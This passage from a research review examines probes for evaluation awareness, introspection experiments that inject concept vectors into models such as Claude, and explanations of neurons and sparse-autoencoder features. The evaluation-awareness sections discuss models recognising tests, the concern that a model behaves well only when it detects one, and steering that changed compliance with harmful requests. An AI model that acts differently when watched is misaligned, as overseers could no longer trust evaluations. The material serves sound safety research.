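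The reasons models give for suspecting a test also point to format, at least in small models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. In models with 12 to 14 billion, about 60% did, and about 35% concerned the purpose of the prompt or a benchmark the model remembered. This fits Manek's suggestion about small and large models, but a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer.

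### Is the retrained probe recognising its sources?

Training on all four kinds of prompt cut the error rate on rewritten requests from 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova takes this to mean that the probe had learned the underlying concept. But each prompt's source still determined its label. The evaluation prompts all came from three benchmarks and MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue, while the deployment prompts were all original or rewritten chats from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations. Devbunova tested the probe on a held-out fifth of this data, which contained no prompts from new sources.

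The probe could therefore have learned to recognise the sources. Users ask about different things than exam writers do, and the language model that rewrote the requests probably left traces of its style. The MuTual prompts are also shorter than the others, because Devbunova matched lengths only between the benchmark questions and the original chats.

The perfect score on MuTual makes this more likely. These prompts are only the opening lines of conversations, which Devbunova calls an approximation. An opening line usually contains little to show that it belongs to a test, so a probe that classifies every one correctly has probably found some other clue. Training the probe without MuTual and then testing it on MuTual would help to settle this, as would a new collection of chats. Until someone does so, we won't know whether the retrained probe reads context.

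In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used Devbunova's prompts to test models' own answers. The best model reached an AUROC of only 0.622. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 0.508, close to guessing, compared with 0.676 on an earlier set of conversations.

Nayan and colleagues also ran a probe experiment that seems to favour genuine awareness. They trained a probe on the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested it on held-out prompts that a language model had reworded. Its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even where the rewording made a model's own answers much worse. They concluded that the internal signal doesn't depend on format. But the test prompts in this dataset are multiple-choice questions on different subjects from the users' requests, and rewording that preserves a prompt's meaning also preserves its subject, so the probe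 could still be using subject to tell them apart. The result is good evidence for the narrower claim that the probe doesn't need the exact original wording.

### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Devbunova's experiment concerned what a probe measures in one model, but the studies of model size also assume that researchers can compare probe scores between models. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested this assumption by writing six introductions that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, and combining them into 36 pairs. Noël used the same tasks with every pair, so any difference between the resulting probes had to come from the introductions. The main analysis scored these probes on the usual 400 prompts in four Qwen2.5 models.

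The three pairs below share an evaluation introduction, which describes a trial that supervisors are watching, and differ only in their description of ordinary use. Each score is again the distance from an AUROC of 0.5 at the best layer, and the correlation is between these scores and the logarithm of model size.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | Correlation with size |
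|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the agent would have reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size, while one who chose the private chat would have reported that it shrinks. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Chaudhary and colleagues' positive trend and Manek's negative one both fall within the range of these correlations.

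With only four models, a correlation can easily be noise. To check for this, Noël split the 400 prompts into random halves and computed the trend for each pair of introductions on each half. The trends from the two halves had a correlation of 0.87, after a correction for the smaller number of prompts, so they were mostly reproducible effects of the introductions.

The probes also pointed in different directions when they were built from different introductions. Two such probes were about 68 degrees apart on average, where 90 degrees would mean they had nothing in common. Probes built from the same introductions but different tasks were almost identical.

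Noël used generalizability theory to measure the size of the problem. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed the theory in 1972 for measurements that depend on how they are taken. Suppose several examiners mark essays by the same students. A strict examiner who takes five points off every essay doesn't change the ranking. But if one examiner rewards style and another rewards accuracy, the ranking depends on who marks the essays. Collecting more essays won't solve this if the same examiner marks them all, but adding examiners will. In Noël's study, the models are the students, the introductions are the examiners and the test prompts are the essays.

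The theory divides the total variance of the scores among these sources. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of it. To see how well a study can rank models, Noël used this formula:

reliability = M / (M + MW/k + MI/n + R/(k × n))

Here M is the variance due to the models, MW is the variance from models responding differently to different introductions, MI is the corresponding variance for test prompts, and R is the remaining variance. k is the number of pairs of introductions, and n is the number of samples of test prompts. Effects that raise or lower every model's score equally don't appear because they can't change a ranking.

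With one pair of introductions and one sample of prompts, the reliability was 0.018; the conventional standard is 0.80. MW was 13 times as large as MI, so even unlimited test prompts would raise the reliability only to 0.021. Unlimited introductions would raise it to 0.54. If the models differ as much as the published scores suggest, about nine pairs of introductions would be enough to reach 0.80.

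Details that researchers rarely report also affected the results. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis that all fit the published description but differed in, for example, which layers they included and how the prompt file marked line endings. When Noël included these versions in the calculation, differences between them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source.

The 0.8% comes from four small models in one family, so the exact figure is unreliable. Noël repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Both positive and negative correlations appeared again, but the reliability ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the experiments. In each of the three families, most introductions gave a positive trend (83% in OLMo-2). Some positive relationship with size may therefore exist, but a study with one pair of introductions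 could easily miss it.

### Comparing probes with meaningless directions

Control tasks train a probe on random labels to help show how much of its score comes from the probe itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed them in 2019. They subtracted the score on random labels from the score on real labels and called the difference selectivity. A probe flexible enough to memorise arbitrary labels will do well on both sets of labels and so have low selectivity.

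Noël adapted this idea to evaluation awareness. The published probes average the difference between a "yes" and a "no" answer over about 200 questions. For each question, Noël chose at random which answer counted as "evaluation", then averaged as before. The resulting direction can't represent evaluation, but it comes from the same prompts and can use the same choice of layers.

Noël compared these directions' scores with those Manek published for four Qwen models. Manek's code contained two prompt layouts, so Noël tested both. On average, the meaningless directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published scores. Three models' published scores were at least two standard deviations above those of the meaningless directions, but each with only one layout (one model with one layout and two with the other).

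Meaningless directions do so well partly because the measure takes the best of dozens of layers and counts an AUROC of 0.3 as highly as one of 0.7, since both are 0.2 away from chance. The test prompts are also easy to separate. A classifier trained on the labels using only word counts separated the two halves of the dataset with an AUROC of 0.993. Even a random direction at a single layer averaged about 0.6 on Noël's measure. Nguyen and colleagues had tested length and special characters, which scored below 0.6, so the surface differences had looked much smaller than they were.

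### Which claims about model size survived?

One claim survived Noël's reanalysis. Chaudhary and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.60 between model size and probe score, which fell only to 0.56 when Noël subtracted the advantage from choosing the best layer. This was a fairly mild test because Noël did not compare Chaudhary and colleagues' probes with meaningless directions, which would have required running all 15 models again, and the correlation still comes from one set of prompts. The result supports the claim that this score rises with size in those models, but it does not establish whether larger models are more aware of being tested.

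Manek's finding about the best layer is also unresolved. Many layers scored nearly the same, so the best one often changed when Noël drew a new sample of test prompts. Its position ranged across 26% of the layers in a typical model and 83% in one model.

Noël also looked at the decision to leave out Qwen. If small Qwen models scored unusually high because they had seen benchmark questions, they should do so whichever pair of introductions the researcher uses. But they outscored the larger Qwen models under only 18 of the 36 pairs. Contamination may still have occurred, but the pattern that led Chaudhary and colleagues to suspect it also depends on the wording.

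Noël made some choices in the analysis after seeing the data. One was a new threshold for how consistently the trends kept the same sign across halves of the test prompts. The result had missed the original threshold but passed the new one. Noël disclosed this and based the conclusion on the correlation of 0.87 instead. An earlier draft had recommended ignoring the first and last layers, but Noël withdrew this advice after a preregistered test on new introductions found no clear benefit.

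### Probes built from matched prompts

The best evidence for genuine evaluation awareness comes from Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They built probes from 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair have the same task, style and length, but one suggests a real user and the other an evaluation, for example by telling the model that it is talking to "an AI evaluator". Probes built this way are unlikely to be detecting multiple-choice layouts.

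In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the probe distinguished honesty-benchmark prompts from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer. A control with random directions suggested that the separation was specific to the probe. The researchers also steered four of the models with the probe directions, and a language model rated each response from 0 to 3 for how clearly it showed awareness of being tested. Steering towards evaluation raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The fourth model, Qwen3-32B, gave irregular results and many empty responses.

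This is better evidence than a probe trained on benchmarks and chats would give, but Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the test prompts still differ in topic, style and length. They argue that these differences are unlikely to dominate the probe because it was built from matched pairs. Noël's meaningless directions also came from matched pairs, each containing the same question with two different answers, yet they still separated the test prompts. Matching the prompts that build a probe therefore doesn't make up for mismatched prompts in its test.

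If the probe measures how strongly a model suspects a test, the model might mention testing more often on prompts with higher readings. Heidari and colleagues found almost no relationship between the two, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. In four of the six models, the correlation was no stronger than for random directions. This is only weak evidence against the probe, because at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness, which left little variation to predict.

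The steering result also has a rival explanation. A vector built from prompts about evaluators may carry only the topic of evaluation, and adding it would then make a model talk about tests whether or not it normally keeps track of being in one. Nayan and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a similar vector and found that it changed more than what the model talked about. Steering towards "evaluation" made harmful requests succeed more often, and steering towards "deployment" made them succeed less often, while random vectors had no such effects. This is the opposite of what safety researchers fear, which is that a model will behave well when it recognises a test.

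A more decisive experiment would test a matched-pair probe on new matched pairs from sources not used to build it. Each pair would present the same request once in a test and once in ordinary use, with several wordings for each. A probe that detects a general sense of being tested should separate these pairs under most wordings and do clearly better than directions built with random labels, while one that detects topic or format should do no better than those directions.

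## What happened to explanations of surprising steering results?

Unlike a probe score, a steering result shows that changing the activations caused the new behaviour. The explanation of why the change had that effect can still be false, as with the formality vector.

One such result has attracted an unusual number of follow-ups. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in October 2025), Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to the activations of the company's Claude models and asked them whether they detected an "injected thought". Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study, sometimes answered yes and named the concept. Lindsey concluded that language models have "some functional introspective awareness" of their internal states.

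### Lindsey's experiment

To make a vector for bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations on the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and that some trials would be controls, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Lindsey added the vector at a single layer, from just before this question until the end of the answer.

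The yes-or-no part of the question is essential because a vector for love makes the word "love" more likely. If the model were asked only what it is thinking about, the vector could lead it to answer "I am thinking about love" even if it had detected nothing about its own state. It is less obvious why the vector would make the model claim that someone has injected a thought.

Lindsey regards a model's description of its own state as introspective if it meets four criteria. The description must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that it would differ if the state differed. The state must influence the description internally, so a description doesn't count if the model inferred its state from what it had already written. Finally, the description must come from a metacognitive representation, which represents the state as a state ("a thought about love") and is not just an impulse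 to produce a word. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence for this last criterion.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the answers on a different set of four criteria. An answer succeeded if it claimed a detection, named the right concept, made the claim before mentioning the concept, and was coherent. At the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the best injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. When Lindsey injected nothing, Opus 4.1 claimed no detections in 100 trials.

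Most trials failed even at the best settings. Weak injections usually had no visible effect, while strong ones produced garbled text or rambling about the concept. Sometimes the concept appeared in an answer that denied any injection: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey tested some simpler explanations. The same vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model still detected 18% of injections when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, which counts against the idea that claiming a detection was just the easiest way to start talking about an injected concept such as bread. Random vectors had to be about four times as long as the concept vectors before the model reported any injection, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept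 vectors worked about as well as the originals at twice the strength, but the concepts the model named followed no pattern. This was an early hint that a model might detect an injection without identifying the concept.

Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and doesn't identify its mechanism. Injection also puts a model in a situation that doesn't occur in training or ordinary use. Details in the answers, such as the claim that a thought felt "overly intense", may be invented. Lindsey takes no position on whether models have subjective experience.

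### A bias towards "yes"

An injection might make "yes" more likely, whatever the question. Victor Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, tested this on a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters and on smaller Qwen and Llama models. A strong enough injection made them answer yes both when he asked whether they detected an injected thought and when he asked whether 1+1=3.

Godet compared the two questions using the logit difference between "yes" and "no", which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". It is zero when the answers are equally likely and negative when "no" is more likely. As the injection got stronger, the logit difference rose in much the same way for both questions.

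Probabilities can hide such a bias. In an invented example, suppose the logit difference starts at −3 for the question about thoughts and −12 for the one about arithmetic, and an injection adds 4 to both. The probability of "yes" rises from 5% to 73% for thoughts, but only from 0.0006% to 0.03% for arithmetic. Lindsey's control was a count of "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so it could have missed a shift like this.

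Godet said that his results had no bearing on larger models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same problem in Llama 3.1 8B, where a general shift towards "yes" explained the whole effect. *Introspection or entropy?* covers 14 models from five families. On average, injection shifted answers towards "yes" no more on the question about thoughts than on factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" But some models showed a large positive difference (+4.14 in Qwen 1.7B) and others a large negative one (−2.83 in Qwen 32B), so the average is a poor guide to any single model.

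In the same post, the author also reversed the factual questions. Injection pushed several models towards "no" when the question was "Is the Earth round?", which a bias towards "yes" can't explain. The author attributes this to injection making models less confident, which moves any firm answer towards even odds. This explanation is also post hoc, and the reversed version of the main question ("Was this a control trial?") gave mixed results.

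In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a stricter design. They injected the vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking about injection. The model could therefore detect the injection only through traces in the stored results of its earlier processing. With no added information in the prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might gain access to its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

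They also asked control questions. Answers moved by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with a clear answer, such as whether Australia is larger than Asia, and by up to 8.0 points on debatable ones, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On four questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, answers moved by up to 25.8 points. With several prompts, these answers moved more than the answer to the question about injection did.

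The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 80. The clear questions can't rule out a general bias toward "yes" of this size, because a question that started at 0.001% would only reach 0.08%. But the debatable questions started near 50% on average, so a bias this strong would probably have moved them much more than 8 points. The clear questions do count against the idea that the injection pulled every answer most of the way to even odds, since that would have moved them by far more than 0.2 points. Neither account explains the largest effect, although the misconception questions show that injection does change answers the model is unsure about.

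Random vectors of the same length raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. With one of the 16 prompts, the random vectors raised it by 10.9 points, but the concept vectors raised it by 45.1.

The evidence from larger models is better. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). Injection rarely changed the answers to factual questions. In the intermediate layers, it mostly lowered the ratio of "yes" to "no" for those questions, but it raised the ratio for the question about thoughts, even in trials where the model then denied an injection. The ratio can reveal shifts too small to change the answer, so it addresses Godet's objection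 better than a count of "yes" answers.

Lederman and Mahowald also found a narrower bias toward affirming strange claims when they asked absurd questions in the same format as the original one. At one layer and strength, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent answers, and answered yes in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the same layer, averaged over strengths, it claimed to detect injected thoughts in 53.9% of coherent answers. This bias could explain a good part of the reported detections at that layer, but not all of them.

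Another way to avoid the bias is to ask something other than a yes-or-no question. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes a task in which a model must identify which of ten positions in a text received the injection. All three models did better than the 10% expected from guessing. Writing the concept's name at a position without injecting anything left accuracy low, so the models weren't just picking out an odd word. Godet got a similar task to work in small models and wrote that this had changed his mind "quite a bit". He now suspects that small models can detect an injection but tend not to report it.

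### Detection without content

Lindsey's success rate combines two abilities, detecting an injection and naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that only the first depends on introspection. In their view, a model detects that something is unusual, and the injected vector then makes the right word more likely as the model writes its answer.

Their most striking evidence is the wrong answers. Qwen named a specific but incorrect concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers (74.8%) were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. But the model that scored the answers was instructed to accept anything related to the concept, so most near misses, such as "river" for "ocean", never counted as wrong. The remaining wrong answers could therefore seem unrelated to the concept even if the models had partial knowledge of it. The low rate of correct answers is stronger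 evidence. Even with this lenient grading, Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of coherent answers at any layer.

Three experiments separated detecting an injected concept from naming it. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald mentioned the concept's name in the conversation before asking the question. At the most effective layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by 17.7 points, while detection rose by at most 11.4 points. In the second, they stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when they had injected it at later layers. In the third, they measured how far into an answer the concepts appeared. "Apple", the model's default guess, came after about 12 words, while correct concepts came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The vector seems to take time to displace the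 default guess.

The mismatch test in *Introspection or entropy?* supports the same conclusion. The author asked each model whether it detected a thought about oceans while injecting either "oceans" or an unrelated concept such as "masquerades". None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to answer yes when the concepts matched.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have the best evidence against a purely content-free account. After removing the vector, they gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a numbered list of nine concepts in random order and asked which one they had injected. With the best of 24 prompts, the model's second-to-last layers favoured the right number 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread. A general tendency to write about death wouldn't make the model choose the right digit from a shuffled list.

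This shows that information about the concept persists. Lederman and Mahowald reply that it may persist without the model recognising it as an injected thought, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. In their own data, with the prompts that revealed most about the concept, the model couldn't tell whether there had been an injection. Across all 24 prompts, how much a prompt revealed about the concept did correlate with how well this model detected injections (0.68), but two larger models showed no significant correlation.

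Lederman and Mahowald also withdrew an explanation of their own. They had asked the steered model whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model, whose conversation it could read. At some layers, it said yes much less often than when they asked about itself, and an early version of their paper took this as evidence that the model has direct access to its own states. But the question about the other model used a much longer prompt. When they asked the model about itself in an equally long prompt, the rate of yes answers was also low. When they asked about another model in a short prompt, the gap shrank but often remained, so they no longer draw a firm conclusion from the gap.

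### A reaction to anything unusual

A model could pass Lindsey's test by reacting to any irregularity. The test has only ordinary trials and injection trials, so "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd here" are true on the same trials. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which only the second statement is true. They left the activations alone but put an instruction in the prompt: "You are obsessed with X. Everything you want to say somehow relates to X."

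They first let the models give only the two answers in Lindsey's design, injection or no injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced the original pattern, detecting a substantial share of injections with few false alarms on ordinary trials. But both also reported an injection on many trials where only the prompt had changed.

The researchers then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. The table shows what a model should choose if it can tell the conditions apart, compared with a model that only registers that something is unusual:

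| Condition | Tells the conditions apart | Registers only that something is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | No intervention | No intervention |
| Instruction in the prompt | Manipulated text | Either kind of intervention |
| Vector added to the activations | Injected thought | Either kind of intervention |

Llama performed near chance and chose "injected thought" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two answer choices but also failed with three. Qwen2.5 72B hardly ever reported any intervention, so its results couldn't be used to test the explanation.

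These failures show that the models' reports don't specifically track changes to their activations. The failures are weaker evidence about whether the models can access their internal states, because a prompt also changes a model's activations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that a model might have access to an unusual state without knowing where it came from. Their Qwen model did about as well when the prompt wrongly said the researchers had retrained its weights, which suggests that it couldn't identify the kind of intervention either.

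The instruction about X was in plain sight, so a model that failed to choose "manipulated text" may have misunderstood the options. Its answers would then reveal little about introspection. A useful positive control would test whether the model can report such instructions when no trial involves an injection. Singh and colleagues also couldn't test the Claude models, because outsiders can't inject vectors into them.

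### Self-reports that a classifier can match

The same paper re-examines a different kind of evidence for introspection. In 2025 Ji-An and colleagues recorded a model's activations on short descriptions of actions, some of which were unethical. They fitted a probe to the activations and used its readings to sort the descriptions into two groups. They showed the model some descriptions with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. The model did better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

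But the groups largely matched the difference between ethical and unethical actions, which the model could judge from the text. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before fitting the probe, which still produced two groups based on the activations but removed their connection to ethics. Accuracy then fell almost to the level of always choosing the larger group. This control resembles Noël's use of meaningless directions for evaluation awareness. Its weakness is that a direction fitted to shuffled labels may matter little to the model's processing, and a model might be able to report only the directions that matter.

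Ji-An and colleagues had also grouped the descriptions by the main directions of variation in the activations, without using ethical labels. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these groups from the vectors for each description's words, taken before the model had processed them. The classifier matched or exceeded the model's accuracy with the same number of examples.

They found the same in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), who gave models false information that conflicted with what they had learned, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The labels rated how strongly the activations reflected each answer on a three-level scale. Llama 3 70B predicted the level for the true answer correctly 46% of the time, and Gemma 3 27B did so 48% of the time. A classifier that received only the vectors for "France" and "Rome" reached 50% and 57%, respectively.

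These results overturn the claim that the two studies demonstrate introspection, since a system with no access to the model's later activations can do the tasks as well. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show that the models lack such access.

### A failed replication on Llama 3.1 405B

If introspective awareness comes with size and training, other large chatbots should have it too. An independent researcher tried to repeat Lindsey's experiment on Llama 3.1 405B and found no successes in 400 trials with an injection, and no false positives in 80 controls. The model answered coherently at low injection strengths but didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept in the middle of nonsense. The researcher tentatively suggested that the ability comes from how Anthropic trains Claude.

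The experiment used only two concepts, "love" and "all caps", which is a serious limitation because detection varies widely between concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a detection rate of 97% for trees and 0% for monuments in Gemma 3 27B. The researcher also ran a compressed version of Llama, with its weights stored at lower precision, and used different software to inject the vectors, either of which could have disrupted the effect.

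The choice of layer may matter more. Lederman and Mahowald got positive results from the same model. With injections at layer 30, it claimed a detection in 31.7% of coherent answers and named the right concept in 12.9%. The detection rate was only 4.3% at layer 70, and the rate of naming the right concept was only 0.7% at layer 80. The failed replication used injections at layers 70 to 100, so it mostly tested layers where one would expect few detections. Its scoring was also stricter, since it required all four of Lindsey's criteria and counted incoherent answers as failures.

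The null result is good evidence that the ability is easy to miss, but it doesn't show that Llama lacks it. The explanation that only Claude's training produces the ability doesn't fit the positive results from Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

### A mechanism for detection

The strongest positive follow-up is by Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey. They looked for the parts of Gemma 3 27B that produce reports of injected thoughts, using a tool related to the sparse autoencoder to split the computation in the model's layers into features.

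They found a two-stage process. Just after the injection, a very large number of features, which they call evidence carriers, become more active. Each carrier responds to changes in its own preferred direction, so different concepts activate different carriers. Later features, called gates, are active by default and promote the answer "no". The carriers suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes".

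Interventions support this account. When the researchers reset the most important gates to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from trials with an injection into trials without one, the model claimed to detect an injection up to 25.1% of the time. When they forced the model to name the concept, resetting the gates lowered its success rate much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and naming are largely separate.

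Macar and colleagues also tested whether the vectors simply push the model in a "yes" direction. If so, reversing a vector should push it towards "no". They took pairs of concepts that the model detected easily and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions produced detections, which a single "yes" direction can't explain.

A more general bias remains possible. Many of the gates correspond to words that come before or inside negative answers to questions. If injections suppress features that promote "no" in general, they could also affect answers that have nothing to do with injected thoughts. A good follow-up would be to measure the same gates while the model answers factual questions.

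The ability to detect an injected thought depends on training that comes after a model learns to predict text. Before this training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection, about as often as in trials with one. In OLMo, a model whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, false positives fell to almost zero after a stage that teaches the model to prefer some answers to others. But the same kind of training may make models too reluctant to report an injection. When the researchers removed from Gemma a direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

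They could also train the ability directly. Adding a single learned vector raised detection by 74.7 points on concepts they had not used to train it, with no false positives. Macar and colleagues also describe work by Rivera and Africa (2026), who retrained a model to detect steering. The model detected up to 95.5% of injections and correctly named 71.2% of new concepts, again with no false positives, but it became worse at refusing harmful requests.

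Macar and colleagues take these gains as a sign that models have more introspective ability than they usually display. Singh and colleagues warn that training could instead create a new mechanism for the task. The evidence for the learned vector is mixed. The layers that mattered for detection stayed roughly the same, which suggests that the vector strengthened an existing process, but the most important gate contributed much less than before.

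### Where each claim stands

Later tests have narrowed the claim that models can detect an injection. A bias towards answering "yes" explains the original effect in several small models, but it doesn't explain all of it in larger ones, and it can't explain how models correctly identify the injected position. The larger models may detect only that something is unusual.

The claim that models can identify injected concepts has also become narrower. Models sometimes name the right concept, and information about it can remain after the researcher removes the vector. But the vector itself makes the model more likely to output the concept's name, and nobody has shown that a model names the concept because it recognises an injected thought.

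Researchers at several institutions have reproduced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, so the claim that it isn't limited to Claude held up. But the effect doesn't appear in every model, and it is hard to predict from one model to the next. The document that helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B so much cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, because Llama then reported an injection in 97% of the trials without one.

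It is still undecided whether Gemma introspects in the strong sense. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain length. The rule could detect injections reliably, but it wouldn't represent anything as a state of its own. The carriers and gates in Gemma might be a more elaborate version of such a rule. To find out, Singh and colleagues suggest separating the signal that triggers a report from what it supposedly represents, for example by testing activation vectors that are long without any injection and injections that leave the length unchanged. It would also help to know whether Gemma uses the signal for anything besides answering the question, such as becoming more cautious when its own processing has gone wrong.

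## What happened to explanations of features, neurons and circuits?

Researchers who build a probe or a steering vector start with a property and look for it in the activations. To explain a neuron, a feature or a circuit, they start with that part of the network and ask what it does. This question has far more possible answers, and they often settle on one after looking at a few examples.

### Neurons explained by GPT-4

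In 2023 researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. A neuron is a number that a layer computes from its input. For each neuron, GPT-4 described the text excerpts that activated it most strongly, then rated its description on ten excerpts. Language models later did much the same for SAE features.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the top-rated explanations. Only 0.6% of neurons had explanations rated this highly. The observational test checked whether a neuron is active on everything its explanation covers and on nothing else. A language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether these fit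 the explanation. The neuron said to respond to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the examples that fit its explanation, and 50% of the examples that activated the neuron fit the explanation. When the researchers paired explanations with random neurons, the combined score was zero, so GPT-4's explanations contained real information. But GPT-4's ratings did not predict which of these explanations would do well (the correlation was −0.1). The test was strict in that it counted a neuron as active whenever its value was above zero, while GPT-4 had written its explanations from strong activations.

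The intervention test checked whether the model uses these neurons to handle the concept. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, setting it to the value it has when the model reads "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, times and locations, which appear in about 27% of all explanations. They changed many neurons at once, starting with those that GPT-4 had rated highest.

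On most tasks, changing neurons chosen by their explanations worked no better than changing the same number of random neurons. Changing neurons explained as responding to numbers worked better than changing random ones, but much worse than changing neurons the researchers had picked because their activity closely followed the concept. The test can therefore detect an effect, although this last group had an advantage because the researchers chose it using the test inputs. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron produced the predicted answer.

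These results considerably narrowed what can be claimed for GPT-4's explanations. The explanations give a rough idea of when a neuron is active, but there is little evidence that they describe what the model uses the neuron for.

### Features for reasoning

Several research groups have searched sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for features that represent reasoning. They compare a model's activations on step-by-step solutions and on other text, then pick the features that differ most. But words such as "wait" and "let" are unusually common in step-by-step solutions, so a feature that responds only to these words would also be picked.

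In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the two explanations against each other. They took the 100 most promising features from each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then found the words that activated each feature most strongly in the solutions and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. Adding "wait" to a news article, for example, should activate a feature that tracks the word but make little difference to one that tracks reasoning.

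Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination became more active, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% showed a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations). Ma and colleagues also tried several ways of inserting the words and kept the strongest result for each feature, which made it easier for a feature to cross a threshold. So the 90% figure overstates how many of the features are simply word detectors.

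They then asked another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to try to refute the idea that features track reasoning, using 248 features that had shown no clear effect. Gemini guessed what each feature responds to and wrote text that fit the guess but contained no reasoning. It also paraphrased the solutions that had activated the feature most, keeping the reasoning and changing the wording. It had up to ten rounds to find cases where the feature was active on text without reasoning or nearly inactive on text with reasoning. It classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

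This second test is less convincing than the first. Few features respond perfectly to anything, so ten rounds of searching for exceptions might defeat almost any explanation. Running the same search on a feature with an uncontroversial meaning would show how much a failure counts against an explanation. Another weakness is that Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdict.

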